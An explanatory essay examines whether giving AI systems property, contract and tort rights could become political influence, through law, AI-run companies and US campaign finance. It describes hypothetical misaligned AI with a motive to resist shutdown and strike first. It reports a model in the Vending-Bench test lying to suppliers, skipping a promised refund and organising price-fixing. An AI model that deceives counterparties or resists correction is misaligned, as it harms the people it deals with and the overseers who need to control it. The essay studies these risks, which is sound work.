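# Could economic rights for AI systems become political influence and legitimacy?

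## The proposal to give AI systems economic rights

Economic rights, which lawyers also call private law rights, would let an AI system own property, make contracts that courts enforce, and bring tort claims (lawsuits against someone who has wrongfully harmed it or its property). No AI system holds these rights today. The best-developed argument for granting them is that they would make humans safer, because an AI system that can earn and keep things by trading with humans has a reason not to fight humans.

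Companies already hold the same three rights, and they also lobby legislators, pay for election advertising and take governments to court. If the law let AI systems grow rich, they might also buy influence over lawmaking, and people might come to see them as legitimate participants in politics. How serious these risks are depends partly on what the proposal would give AI systems, and why.

### AI systems as property

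In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the fact that an AI system is legally software, which belongs to someone. Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. Their article appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in June 2026. Goldstein (2024) posted a first draft under the same title in August 2024.

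As they describe current law, an AI system has no rights or duties, however capable it becomes. The owner may prompt, copy, constrain, alter or delete it at will, and police and courts will back the owner against anyone who interferes. If such a system agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, the other side could take the design and refuse to provide the computing time, since the AI system would have no enforceable contract. If the other side did provide it, the owner could take it. The owner could even promise the system a share and then break the promise.

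An AI system has no money of its own to spend on politics. Its owner may spend what the system earns, but the money and any influence it buys belong to the owner.

### Why Salib and Goldstein expect conflict

The article concerns future systems that could replace human labour across much of the economy, known as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Salib and Goldstein assume that these systems are at least partly misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals humans do not want, and that they can reason strategically, predicting what people will do and planning around it. They also assume that the systems have "moderate" power, enough that people cannot reliably control them but not enough to defeat humanity without risk. The argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

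An AI company has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system, because a replacement whose goals fit the company's better is worth more. The system cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down, so it has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", each of which can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of value.

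| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had ignored each other. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. It depends on the order of the payoffs, so the exact numbers matter little.

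Two familiar legal remedies fail on this account. Threats of punishment do not deter a system that already expects deletion, because it has nothing further to lose. Protecting AI systems against deletion or forced changes to their goals, much as anti-cruelty laws protect animals, changes the payoffs only by moving value from humans to AIs.

With the numbers above, treating the system better can just barely keep the peace. Humans who exploit a compliant system could give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat it better, keeping 3,500. The system would then do better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and humans would still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone (3,000). But if exploiting a compliant system yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the bargain would fail. Humans would have to transfer at least 1,000 to keep the system peaceful, which would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000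 they would get by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein add that humans bear all the losses from such protections, so an AI system would have reason to doubt that they will last.

### How trade changes the game

Contract rights work differently because trade makes both parties better off. Without a court, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by taking what the other offers and handing over nothing, so they don't trade. If a court will make whoever breaks the deal pay for it, both do best by keeping the deal. In the model, each side then gains 3 units from a sale, compared with 1 if there is no sale.

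Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary deals between humans and AIs, such as computing time for a vaccine, repeated many times, rather than on a peace treaty, which no court would be left to enforce after a war. Each deal brings each side only 3 units, against 5,000 for a successful one-sided attack, but trade can continue while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds each side has 5,001 units, more than the attack would have brought. An appendix uses smaller numbers, with 10 units for a one-sided attack and 4 for each round of honest trade, so that three rounds are enough. Both versions leave out discounting, which means valuing a later payoff less than an earlier one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only raise the number of rounds needed, though a steep enough discount would keep the total below 5,000 forever.

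Economic rights would still not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack. Mutual attack therefore remains a stable outcome alongside mutual trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. Granting rights to AI systems that humans could easily have dominated would also make humans' peaceful intentions easier to believe, because humans would be giving up something real. Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer granting the rights too early to granting them too late, and suggest doing it "as soon as the AIs can beneficially use them".

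Under that schedule, AI systems would begin to earn and save while humans were still free to write the rules on how these systems may spend. By the time the systems were powerful enough to worry about, they would have had years to build up wealth.

For AI systems and people to keep trading, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by paying others to do work it could do better itself if its own time or equipment has a more valuable use. An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for its main goal. Salib and Goldstein accept that this reasoning fails if the scarce resource is something humans also need to live, such as energy.

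Contract rights depend on property and tort rights. Without property rights, anyone could seize what an AI system had earned, so its bargains would be worthless. People could also threaten to damage or destroy the system unless it accepted their terms, if it had no tort rights. Salib and Goldstein give a human precedent in a footnote. When the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, the merchants' foreign creditors could not recover what they were owed, and outsiders became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants.

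Other writers consider broader rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for AI systems to have inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they need to exist. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers giving AI systems many of the rights that adult humans have, and says this would probably be very unpopular. Salib and Goldstein's package is the better test case because it is narrower than either. If even contract, property and tort rights give AI systems political influence, the wider packages will too.

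### The argument from growth

Goldstein and Salib have a second argument for the same three rights that doesn't involve war. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of their companion paper, compares AGI systems without rights to serfs and other unfree workers. Unfree labour can make its owners very rich while holding back everybody else. The essay cites the economists Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%.

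The essay traces the damage to four causes. Workers who cannot keep what they produce have little reason to work hard and little reason to invent anything. Owners keep them out of the most valuable jobs when those jobs would help a rival. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic. Workers who cannot own property or sign contracts are also hard to hold to account, because a court has nothing to take from them. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to AI systems, as opposed to serfs. It requires AI systems to have their own goals and to hold back effort when someone else takes the proceeds. According to the essay, current systems already do so to some extent.

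The proposal matters politically because it envisages AI systems holding substantial wealth. The essay gives the example of an economy in which AI systems consume half of all resources. It argues that humans would still be better off once faster growth had made total output more than double that of an economy with unfree AI labour. AI companies might receive a share of their systems' earnings to preserve the incentive to build them. The essay proposes the usual remedy for inequality, with governments taxing and redistributing large fortunes whether humans or AI systems hold them.

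### Rights, influence and legitimacy

"Power" can mean several things, and four of them need separate names. Otherwise, it is confusing to ask whether economic rights would make AI systems politically powerful.

| Term | Meaning | An actor that has it and lacks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Economic rights | The rights to own property, make enforceable contracts and bring tort claims | A small foreign exporter with one American customer. US courts enforce its contract, but it has no vote, no politician acts on its account, and the public has no opinion of it |
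| Political rights | Formal rights to take part in government, such as voting, holding office, protected political speech and campaign giving | A citizen who keeps the vote after a court has handed control of her money and contracts to a guardian |
| Political influence | The ability to change what a government does, with or without political rights | A ransomware gang that locks a city's computers and forces the council to change its plans |
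| Legitimacy | Acceptance by officials and the public that an actor may properly hold its position and press its interests | A school's pupil council, which owns nothing, cannot sue and moves no government, though everyone accepts that it may speak for the pupils |

The citizen under guardianship is the least clear-cut of these examples, because she still owns her property and nobody disputes her place in society. Adult citizens normally have economic rights, political rights and legitimacy together, which is probably why the three are so easy to confuse. Legitimacy here is a fact about people's attitudes, whether or not those attitudes are justified.

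Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, spans the categories in the table. It can be narrow, as with a company, or full, as with an adult citizen. The abstract of an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses "economic rights" to mean contract, property and tort rights, and compares them with the rights corporations already have, so the proposal is for narrow personhood.

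Other people advocate political rights for AI systems, for different reasons. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical system called Emma, with a mind much like an adult human's, which may not vote, own property, make contracts or even express political views. The paper treats this exclusion from politics as a possible wrong to Emma. Salib and Goldstein avoid basing their argument on what people might owe to an AI system. They would give AI systems a right if doing so makes humans safer, and they make no strong prediction about whether political rights would.

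### The conversion argument

Conversion means turning wealth or legal standing held under economic rights into political influence or legitimacy. Parts of the fear that this would happen appear across the literature, but no single author sets it out in full, so the account below is a reconstruction.

1. Economic rights let an AI system gather wealth that it controls.
2. The law lets owners of wealth spend it on politics.
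3. Wealth changes policy.
4. Owning, trading and suing bring legitimacy: officials and the public come to accept AI systems as proper parties in society.
5. Barriers, meaning legal rules that stop an owner of wealth from using it in politics, cannot hold wealth and politics apart.

Therefore, to grant AI systems economic rights is to grant them political influence.

Nothing in the list requires an AI system to vote or hold office. If the premises were true, the conclusion would follow even if a legislature denied AI systems every political right.

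The first three premises form a chain that fails if any one of them is false. Premise 1 would be false, for example, if human trustees controlled the wealth that an AI system legally owned. Premise 4 describes a second effect, which could occur even if AI systems spent nothing on politics, and which would make any influence they did gain harder to take back. Premise 5 addresses the objection that lawmakers could grant the economic rights and forbid the political spending.

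The conclusion also leaves open how much influence is at stake. Owning a corner shop brings a little influence, but people don't treat that as a reason to forbid it. The argument is alarming only if AI systems could gather enough wealth, and wealth affects policy strongly enough, for them to rival the largest human interests. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* on the LessWrong forum, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would not soon own everything. The reply from the authors' side was that this depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods, and that a sector's share of the economy can shrink when it becomes very productive, as happened to manufacturing in the twentieth century.

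Going to court is a second route to influence. It needs little money and barely depends on the first three premises. A judge's decision in one dispute may set a rule that binds many other people, and the proposed rights include the right to sue from the start. A litigant needs standing, the entitlement to have a court hear their claim, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. An AI system that owned property could suffer such an injury if someone harmed that property.

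The comparison with companies makes the argument more persuasive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a critical report for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) expects governments eventually to recognise some form of personhood for AI systems. He observes that law develops by analogy and that the rights of business corporations provide an analogy for AI. He also counts freedom of speech among the rights of persons. If he is right about how lawyers reason, the analogy that makes contract rights for AI look familiar could later support a claim to political speech, even if the legislature that first granted contract rights did not intend this.

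### What the proposal's authors concede

Salib and Goldstein accept premise 1 outright. They write that private law rights are especially empowering because they allow holders to "amass wealth and other resources". The growth argument depends on AI systems doing so.

They also largely accept premises 2 and 3. They say AI systems could build power "in the same way humans do", and their two examples are buying weapons and buying influence "as a tool of soft power". The second example assumes that an AI system could spend money on politics and that the spending would get results. They do not establish either point, since they do not examine election law or the evidence on what political money achieves. They mention influence as one way an AI system might grow strong enough to win a war, but pay little attention to the possibility that it might simply use the influence to get the laws it prefers.

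They concede a similar point when discussing premise 4. The best argument they find against granting rights too soon is that doing so might be irreversible, since it would "change society" as AI systems entered everyday life as legally recognised agents. They answer that if an AI system did something frightening enough, such as trying and failing to seize power, people would unite and override its rights. That is plausible for violence but less convincing for lobbying, which is legal and gradual and may never reach a point where everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

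They reject premise 5 of the conversion argument because they think the law could make AI systems' rights conditional on not investing in political influence. Related work also relies on political safeguards. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, discusses the danger of an AI oligarchy and concludes that the relevant safeguards "will be political", because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The Windfall Trust essay proposes taxation as a remedy for inequality, which also needs a legislature willing to impose it. These safeguards work only if AI wealth has not already shaped the decisions of the people who must adopt and enforce them, so the defence of economic rights depends on premise 5 being false.

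## How an AI system could come to control property

Premise 1 of the conversion argument is that economic rights let an AI system gather wealth that it controls. People often control property that belongs to someone else. A trustee decides how to invest a child's inheritance, and a chief executive spends shareholders' money. The political effect of wealth depends on who decides where it goes, and an AI system could gain that control under three different arrangements.

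An AI system could own assets in its own name, as Salib and Goldstein propose, though this would need new law. Humans could also own a company and have an AI system make its decisions. The shareholders could then replace the system or pay the profits out to themselves, provided they understood what it was doing and could agree. In a third arrangement, an AI system could run a company that has no human shareholders, so nobody inside the company could replace the system or take out the profits.

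In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel (2026) and his co-authors propose a version of the second arrangement called an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, so that courts can trace what an AI does to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power that its AIs need, which would give those AIs a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. They expect A-corps to become lasting entities that have coherent goals and respond rationally to the threat of liability. If so, an A-corp would presumably also respond to the prospect of a favourable law. Its human owners might depend on the same AIs to tell them what the company was doing.

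### Bayern's company without members

American law may already permit the third arrangement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, raised the possibility of a limited liability company (LLC) with no owners. An LLC is an American form of business whose owners, called members, generally don't have to pay its debts themselves. They set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement.

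In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern observes that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. For example, if two firms agree that one will buy the other's surplus electricity whenever a certain program shows "buy", the program's output determines what they owe each other. An operating agreement is also a contract, so it can bind a whole company to a program's output in the same way. Bayern gives a four-step procedure for doing this in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

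1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an AI system, or any other software, determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the software runs on, along with any intellectual property in the software.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software now belongs to a company that it runs. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The software need not be very sophisticated, but someone has to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one loses by default. Bayern suggests retaining a lawyer from the start. He argues only that the company has these private-law capacities, and leaves constitutional rights, such as political speech, to other areas of law.

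Matthew Scherer, who answered Bayern in several blog posts and an article in the *Nevada Law Journal*, objects to step 4. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. Scherer thinks such a company can last only briefly. New York's statute and the model act that many states follow set a default time limit for finding a new member, but Virginia's statute sets none.

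One of Bayern's two ways around the objection is for the founder to create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, as the statute may require. Delaware's law for ordinary corporations stops a company from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

The other way is to keep human members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered strangers who each receive a small fee for joining. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and the founder pays 20 of them to always vote no. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but courts rarely do. This company has human owners on paper, like an A-corp, but none of them can stop the AI system. A law that only required AI-run companies to have human shareholders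 would therefore not guarantee human control.

Only one state would have to accept one of these structures, because American states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed. Legislatures could still repeal the statutes involved, as Bayern acknowledges, and regulators could act against a particular company.

If Bayern is right, an AI system could control wealth through a company before any legislature grants economic rights to AI. That makes premise 1 easier to believe in one respect. It also weakens the conversion argument as a reason to refuse those rights, because an AI system could still control wealth this way without them. However, a human founder would have to be willing to give the company away.

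### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, considers who might do that. He uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and the algorithm's creator can no longer modify it. He doubts Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes but accepts that the pair of companies owning each other would work.

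The people LoPucki describes founding algorithmic entities include terrorists, people who want software to promote their products or harass their opponents, and philanthropists who don't trust charities to follow their instructions. People could also leave their wealth to such an entity when they die, for any purpose they liked. That seems the most likely way for one to enter politics with a large fortune, since it would not have to earn the money first.

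LoPucki fears these companies mainly because a company gives an algorithm an identity. The algorithm could hire people to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court, and outsiders might never learn that no human was in charge. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in control of them. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best at crime, because they are harder to catch than human-run firms and impossible to punish.

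Arbel and his co-authors expect the reverse, that AI-run companies will obey the law because they have assets to lose. Who is right depends partly on whether courts can find those assets, and LoPucki has good reasons to doubt that they can. Most American states did not ask who owned the companies they registered, and a company can move its registration to a place with looser rules. Governments compete for the registration fees, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make companies name the people who control them had been before Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

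LoPucki also says an algorithmic entity would have the right to spend money on political campaigns, and considers the part such entities might play in opposing reform of company law. They would have a motive to oppose it because it would threaten their existence.

### Argentina's bill

In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill that would create a legal category for AI-run companies. He described it in the *Financial Times* on June 4 as a law for "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would run and which would not need human shareholders. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), Milei argued that such businesses cannot exist without limited liability, the rule that investors can lose only what they put in. He compared the change to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cited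 a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a blockchain organisation could count as a general partnership, whose partners are all personally liable for its debts.

The bill's text is more modest than the article. Article 14, which MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes, defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The definition does not address ownership. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, told CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as cashierless supermarkets. An automated company would pay from its own assets for any damage its AI systems cause. It would also be the only legal person involved, so the bill would not let an AI system own anything in its own name.

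Sources disagree about whether people would have to run an automated company. Company lawyers told CNA that it would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely". But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the text sent to the Senate as allowing AI agents to fill the board of directors in place of people.

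The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run partly on programs stored on a blockchain (a ledger kept on many computers) and often let members vote with digital tokens. This is the bill's most autonomous format, but it still needs a human representative to sign documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations the DAO takes on when it is formed. The DAO would have to identify its token holders. A spokesperson for the president's office told CNA that anonymous DAOs could continue outside the scheme but would not get its legal benefits.

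The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised Milei's plan, warning that giving AI too much power may reduce corporate accountability. His concern also applies to politics. Journalists and voters can normally ask a company's directors why it lobbied for a law or sued to overturn one, and those directors have reputations to protect. If an AI system made the decision and the human administrator only signed the papers, questioning the administrator would reveal little about the reasons for it.

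Some Argentine critics were more worried about the people behind the company. Ricardo Nissen, who twice ran the agency that oversees companies in Buenos Aires, told senators that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from answering for anything, as La Nación's *Senado* reports. The University of Buenos Aires researchers argued that the people who build or finance an AI-run company have less reason to supervise it if they are too far removed from the damage it causes. Milei's comparison with the Dutch East India Company leaves out this drawback of limited liability, though every ordinary company has some of the same problem.

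The government has since retreated. The first committee hearing, where deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger defended the bill, ended without a committee report, according to El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced a change that would require every automated company to name a responsible human. iProfesional called this a reversal in its headline, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). At the start of October 2026 the bill was still before the Senate.

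### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho statute prohibits granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and also covers animals, plants, land and bodies of water.

Both laws block the first arrangement, in which an AI system owns property in its own name. Neither clearly affects the other two. A company that takes its decisions from an AI system is still the legal owner of its property. A judge in Utah might treat a memberless LLC as a disguised way of recognising AI personhood, but an AI-run company with ordinary human shareholders would be hard to challenge on that ground. Utah is also one of the states that have set up legal frameworks for businesses to experiment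 with AI.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, goes much further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and bar them from owning or controlling property. It would also forbid them to serve as a company's director, officer or manager. This ban directly targets AI-run companies, but it would be easy to evade. A human manager could hold the title and approve whatever the AI system recommended. A company could also form in another state, since Ohio would normally apply that state's law to the company's internal governance. Ohio's legislature could try to override that practice.

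### Whether AI agents can earn and keep money

An AI system gains little from legal control of a company if it cannot run the company at a profit. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in early 2025 to measure this ability. A language model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for many simulated days. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold goods.

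Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first models Andon Labs tested, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while the one human who tried the task finished with about $840. But the model was unreliable. In one run it wrongly concluded its business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Later models did better on a revised version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. Andon Labs found that the model had promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and had lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a separate version with competing machines, it organised price-fixing. These results suggest that a system good at making money may also be willing to make it dishonestly, which matters if the same system later deals with officials.

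In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose products, set prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system, while humans restocked the shelves. The shop's balance fell from about $1,000 to below $800. Staff talked the model into giving discounts, and it bought a batch of tungsten cubes and sold them at a loss.

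In a second phase, the companies used newer Claude models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for checking costs, and added another AI system as its manager. The shop made money in most weeks. But late in 2025, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI system running a similar machine in their newsroom to give its stock away, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. The customers in these offices enjoyed trying to trick the system, and an AI system with a fortune would attract people with stronger reasons to trick it.

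These are small businesses, and the 2025 shop results come from models that are now old. Still, experts told CNA in July 2026 that AI agents were not yet advanced enough to make business decisions entirely on their own. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups, told CNA that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs are increasingly moving money from hiring people to buying computing power that does the same work. If this continues, AI systems could make more of the decisions in human-owned companies without anyone founding a non-human corporation.

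## What the law lets non-human owners spend on politics

Premise 2 of the conversion argument is that the law lets owners of wealth spend it on politics. In the United States this is true of companies, with the large exception that they may not give their own money to candidates for federal office. An AI system that ran a company could use the same channels as any human chief executive. An AI system that owned assets in its own name would be in a more unusual legal position, because Congress wrote the election and lobbying statutes without such owners in mind.

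Money reaches federal politics in three main ways.

| Channel | Example | Federal rule for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A cheque to a senator's campaign, or an advertisement planned with her staff | Company funds are off limits. A company may run a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary gifts from its shareholders, managers and their families and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election |
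| Independent expenditure | An advertisement urging voters to re-elect the senator, made without coordinating with any campaign | No limit. A company may also give any amount to a super PAC, a group that only spends independently |
| Lobbying | Paying someone to persuade the senator's staff to change a bill | No limit, but the company may have to disclose it |

States set their own rules for state elections. Utah, whose 2024 law denies AI systems personhood, has long had no limit on what companies may give to candidates for state office.

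### Why companies may spend

The line between contributions and independent spending comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had capped at $1,000 both what a person could give a candidate per election and what they could spend independently on a named candidate per year. The Supreme Court upheld the cap on contributions because a donor shows support by giving any amount, the speech the money pays for is the candidate's, and a large contribution may buy a favour. It struck down the cap on independent spending because that money pays for the spender's own message, and a full-page newspaper advertisement could cost nearly seven times the annual cap. The Court also thought politicians were less likely to trade favours for advertising that the spender had not coordinated with them. It refused to let Congress restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively louder voice, an idea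 it called "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) extended this protection to companies. Massachusetts had barred them from spending on most referendums, and several wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a majority of five, asked whether the law suppressed speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect. He thought the state's highest court had been wrong to ask instead whether companies have the same free-speech rights as people. In his view, debate about taxes was plainly protected, and the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that companies owe their wealth to advantages the state gave them, and that the state "need not permit its own creation to consume it".

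*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) applied Powell's reasoning to candidate elections. A conservative non-profit company wanted to distribute a hostile film about Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred companies from paying for such material out of their own funds. The Court struck down the ban five to four. An earlier decision had allowed such bans because companies' wealth reflects business success rather than public support for their ideas. Justice Anthony Kennedy came close to stating premise 2 as constitutional law when he answered that all speakers use "money amassed from the economic marketplace to fund their speech".

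Kennedy had two arguments for protecting companies, and they lead to different results when the spender is an AI system. One is Powell's argument that voters are entitled to hear a message whoever pays for it. If that were enough, an AI system's advertisement about tax policy would deserve the same protection as a bank's. The other is that companies are "associations of citizens", so silencing the company silences the people in it. A company with no human members is not an association of citizens, and neither is an AI system that owns itself. The Supreme Court has never had to choose between the arguments, because every company that has come before it had people behind it.

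Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting for four justices, thought the identity of the speaker often matters. Companies cannot vote or hold office. The people who control them may live abroad, and their interests may conflict with those of voters. Limited liability and perpetual life help companies gather money, but legislatures granted these advantages to promote business. Stevens also argued that the shareholders are hardly the ones speaking when a company buys an advertisement, since they may disagree with it or never hear of it. In his view, a ban on using company money therefore silences nobody, because everyone involved can still spend their own. He added, sarcastically, that on the majority's reasoning it might be unconstitutional to deny companies the vote, because voting is also a form of expression.

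Part of this dissent fits AI systems badly. Stevens wrote that companies have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires", whereas Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems that pursue their own goals. If such a system paid for an advertisement, the message would fairly clearly be its own. But Stevens's objection that companies are outside the political community applies more strongly to AI systems, and a future Court that wanted to deny them political speech could build its reasoning on that objection.

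### The 2026 ruling on party spending

The Court has moved further from Stevens since then. On June 30, 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), it voted six to three to remove the limits on coordinated party spending, such as a television advertisement that a party pays for after consulting the candidate. The limit for a national party committee's coordinated spending on a Senate candidate had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million, depending on the state. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) places the decision in a series that also ended Arizona's scheme for equalising candidates' funds and the cap on one person's total donations in national elections.

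Congress may now restrict campaign money only to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption (a contribution exchanged for an official act) or the appearance of it. Reducing a donor's influence, access or claim on a politician's gratitude is not a sufficient reason. The Democratic Party's lawyers had argued that unlimited coordinated spending invites such corruption, because a donor can give far more to a party than to a candidate. The majority thought that disclosure, contribution limits and the rules against earmarking a party contribution for one candidate dealt with that risk.

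The ruling's direct effect on companies is small. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the ruling does not change the limits on company PACs or companies' freedom to fund outside groups. Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* adds that the limits on gifts to parties remain.

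The reasoning could matter more for AI systems than the result. According to the Supreme Court, Congress may not restrict campaign spending "to enhance or diminish the relative influence of certain groups or views". The most natural reason for restricting AI systems' political spending is that they might otherwise have too much influence. If the First Amendment protects the spending, Congress couldn't use that reason and would have to show a danger of something close to bribery. Defenders of a restriction would do better to argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect the spending.

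Covington thinks the decision also weakens the ban on political gifts by federal contractors, at least for gifts to super PACs. That ban would otherwise apply to an AI-run company that sold its services to the government. The ban on contributions from company funds may be less secure too. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2003 partly because people could use companies to get around the limits on their own gifts, and the 2026 majority is much more suspicious of that kind of argument.

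### An AI system with its own assets

If a legislature let an AI system own property but passed no rules about politics, whether campaign law covered the system would depend on the word "person". Under the federal statute, that word "includes" an individual, partnership, committee, association, corporation, labour organisation, or "any other organization or group of persons". An AI system is not obviously any of these. Courts usually read "individual" in a statute to mean a human being, and a federal appeals court relied on that reading in 2022 when it refused to let an AI system be named as the inventor on a patent. But "includes" suggests that the list is not complete, so a court could add to it.

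If an AI system is not a "person", the statute, read literally, would neither limit its political spending nor require anyone to disclose it. The limits and reporting duties apply to contributions and independent expenditures. The statute defines a contribution as a gift by a person and, as the Supreme Court notes, an independent expenditure as "an expenditure by a person". A court would probably strain to avoid leaving an AI system's spending unregulated, perhaps by treating the money as coming from whoever deployed the system. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign law, could normally give an opinion in advance, but according to Covington it had too few members to issue one when the 2026 ruling came out.

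If an AI system did count as a person, it might have more freedom than a company has. The ban on contributions covers corporations, national banks and unions. A "person" that is none of these may give a candidate $3,500 per election and a national party committee $44,300 a year. These limits would do little to restrain AI systems, which, as Salib and Goldstein observe, can copy themselves and work in parallel. If each copy owned its own money and counted as a separate person, a thousand copies could give one candidate $3.5 million per election and a party committee $44.3 million a year, and since June 2026 the party could spend all of it in consultation with the candidate. Federal law forbids giving in someone else's name, which would stop one rich system from giving its money through copies, but it might not stop copies from giving money they had each earned. Congress has addressed a similar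 problem by making the PACs of a parent company and its subsidiaries share one set of limits.

Much would depend on the kind of legal personhood a legislature chose. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes "fictional" persons, such as companies, which the law creates and whose rights it can decide, from "natural" persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognises as having rights because of what they are. Under international law and most national laws, recognition as a natural person brings freedom of speech. The company model, which Salib and Goldstein follow, seems to let lawmakers grant contract rights without political ones, although Massachusetts tried roughly this with actual companies and lost in *Bellotti*.

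### Lobbying by software

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the main federal lobbying law, doesn't restrict who may lobby or how much they may spend. It mostly requires lobbyists to register and report. Its definition of a "lobbying contact" includes electronic messages to members of Congress, their staff and senior officials on behalf of a client, so an email that software wrote and sent could qualify.

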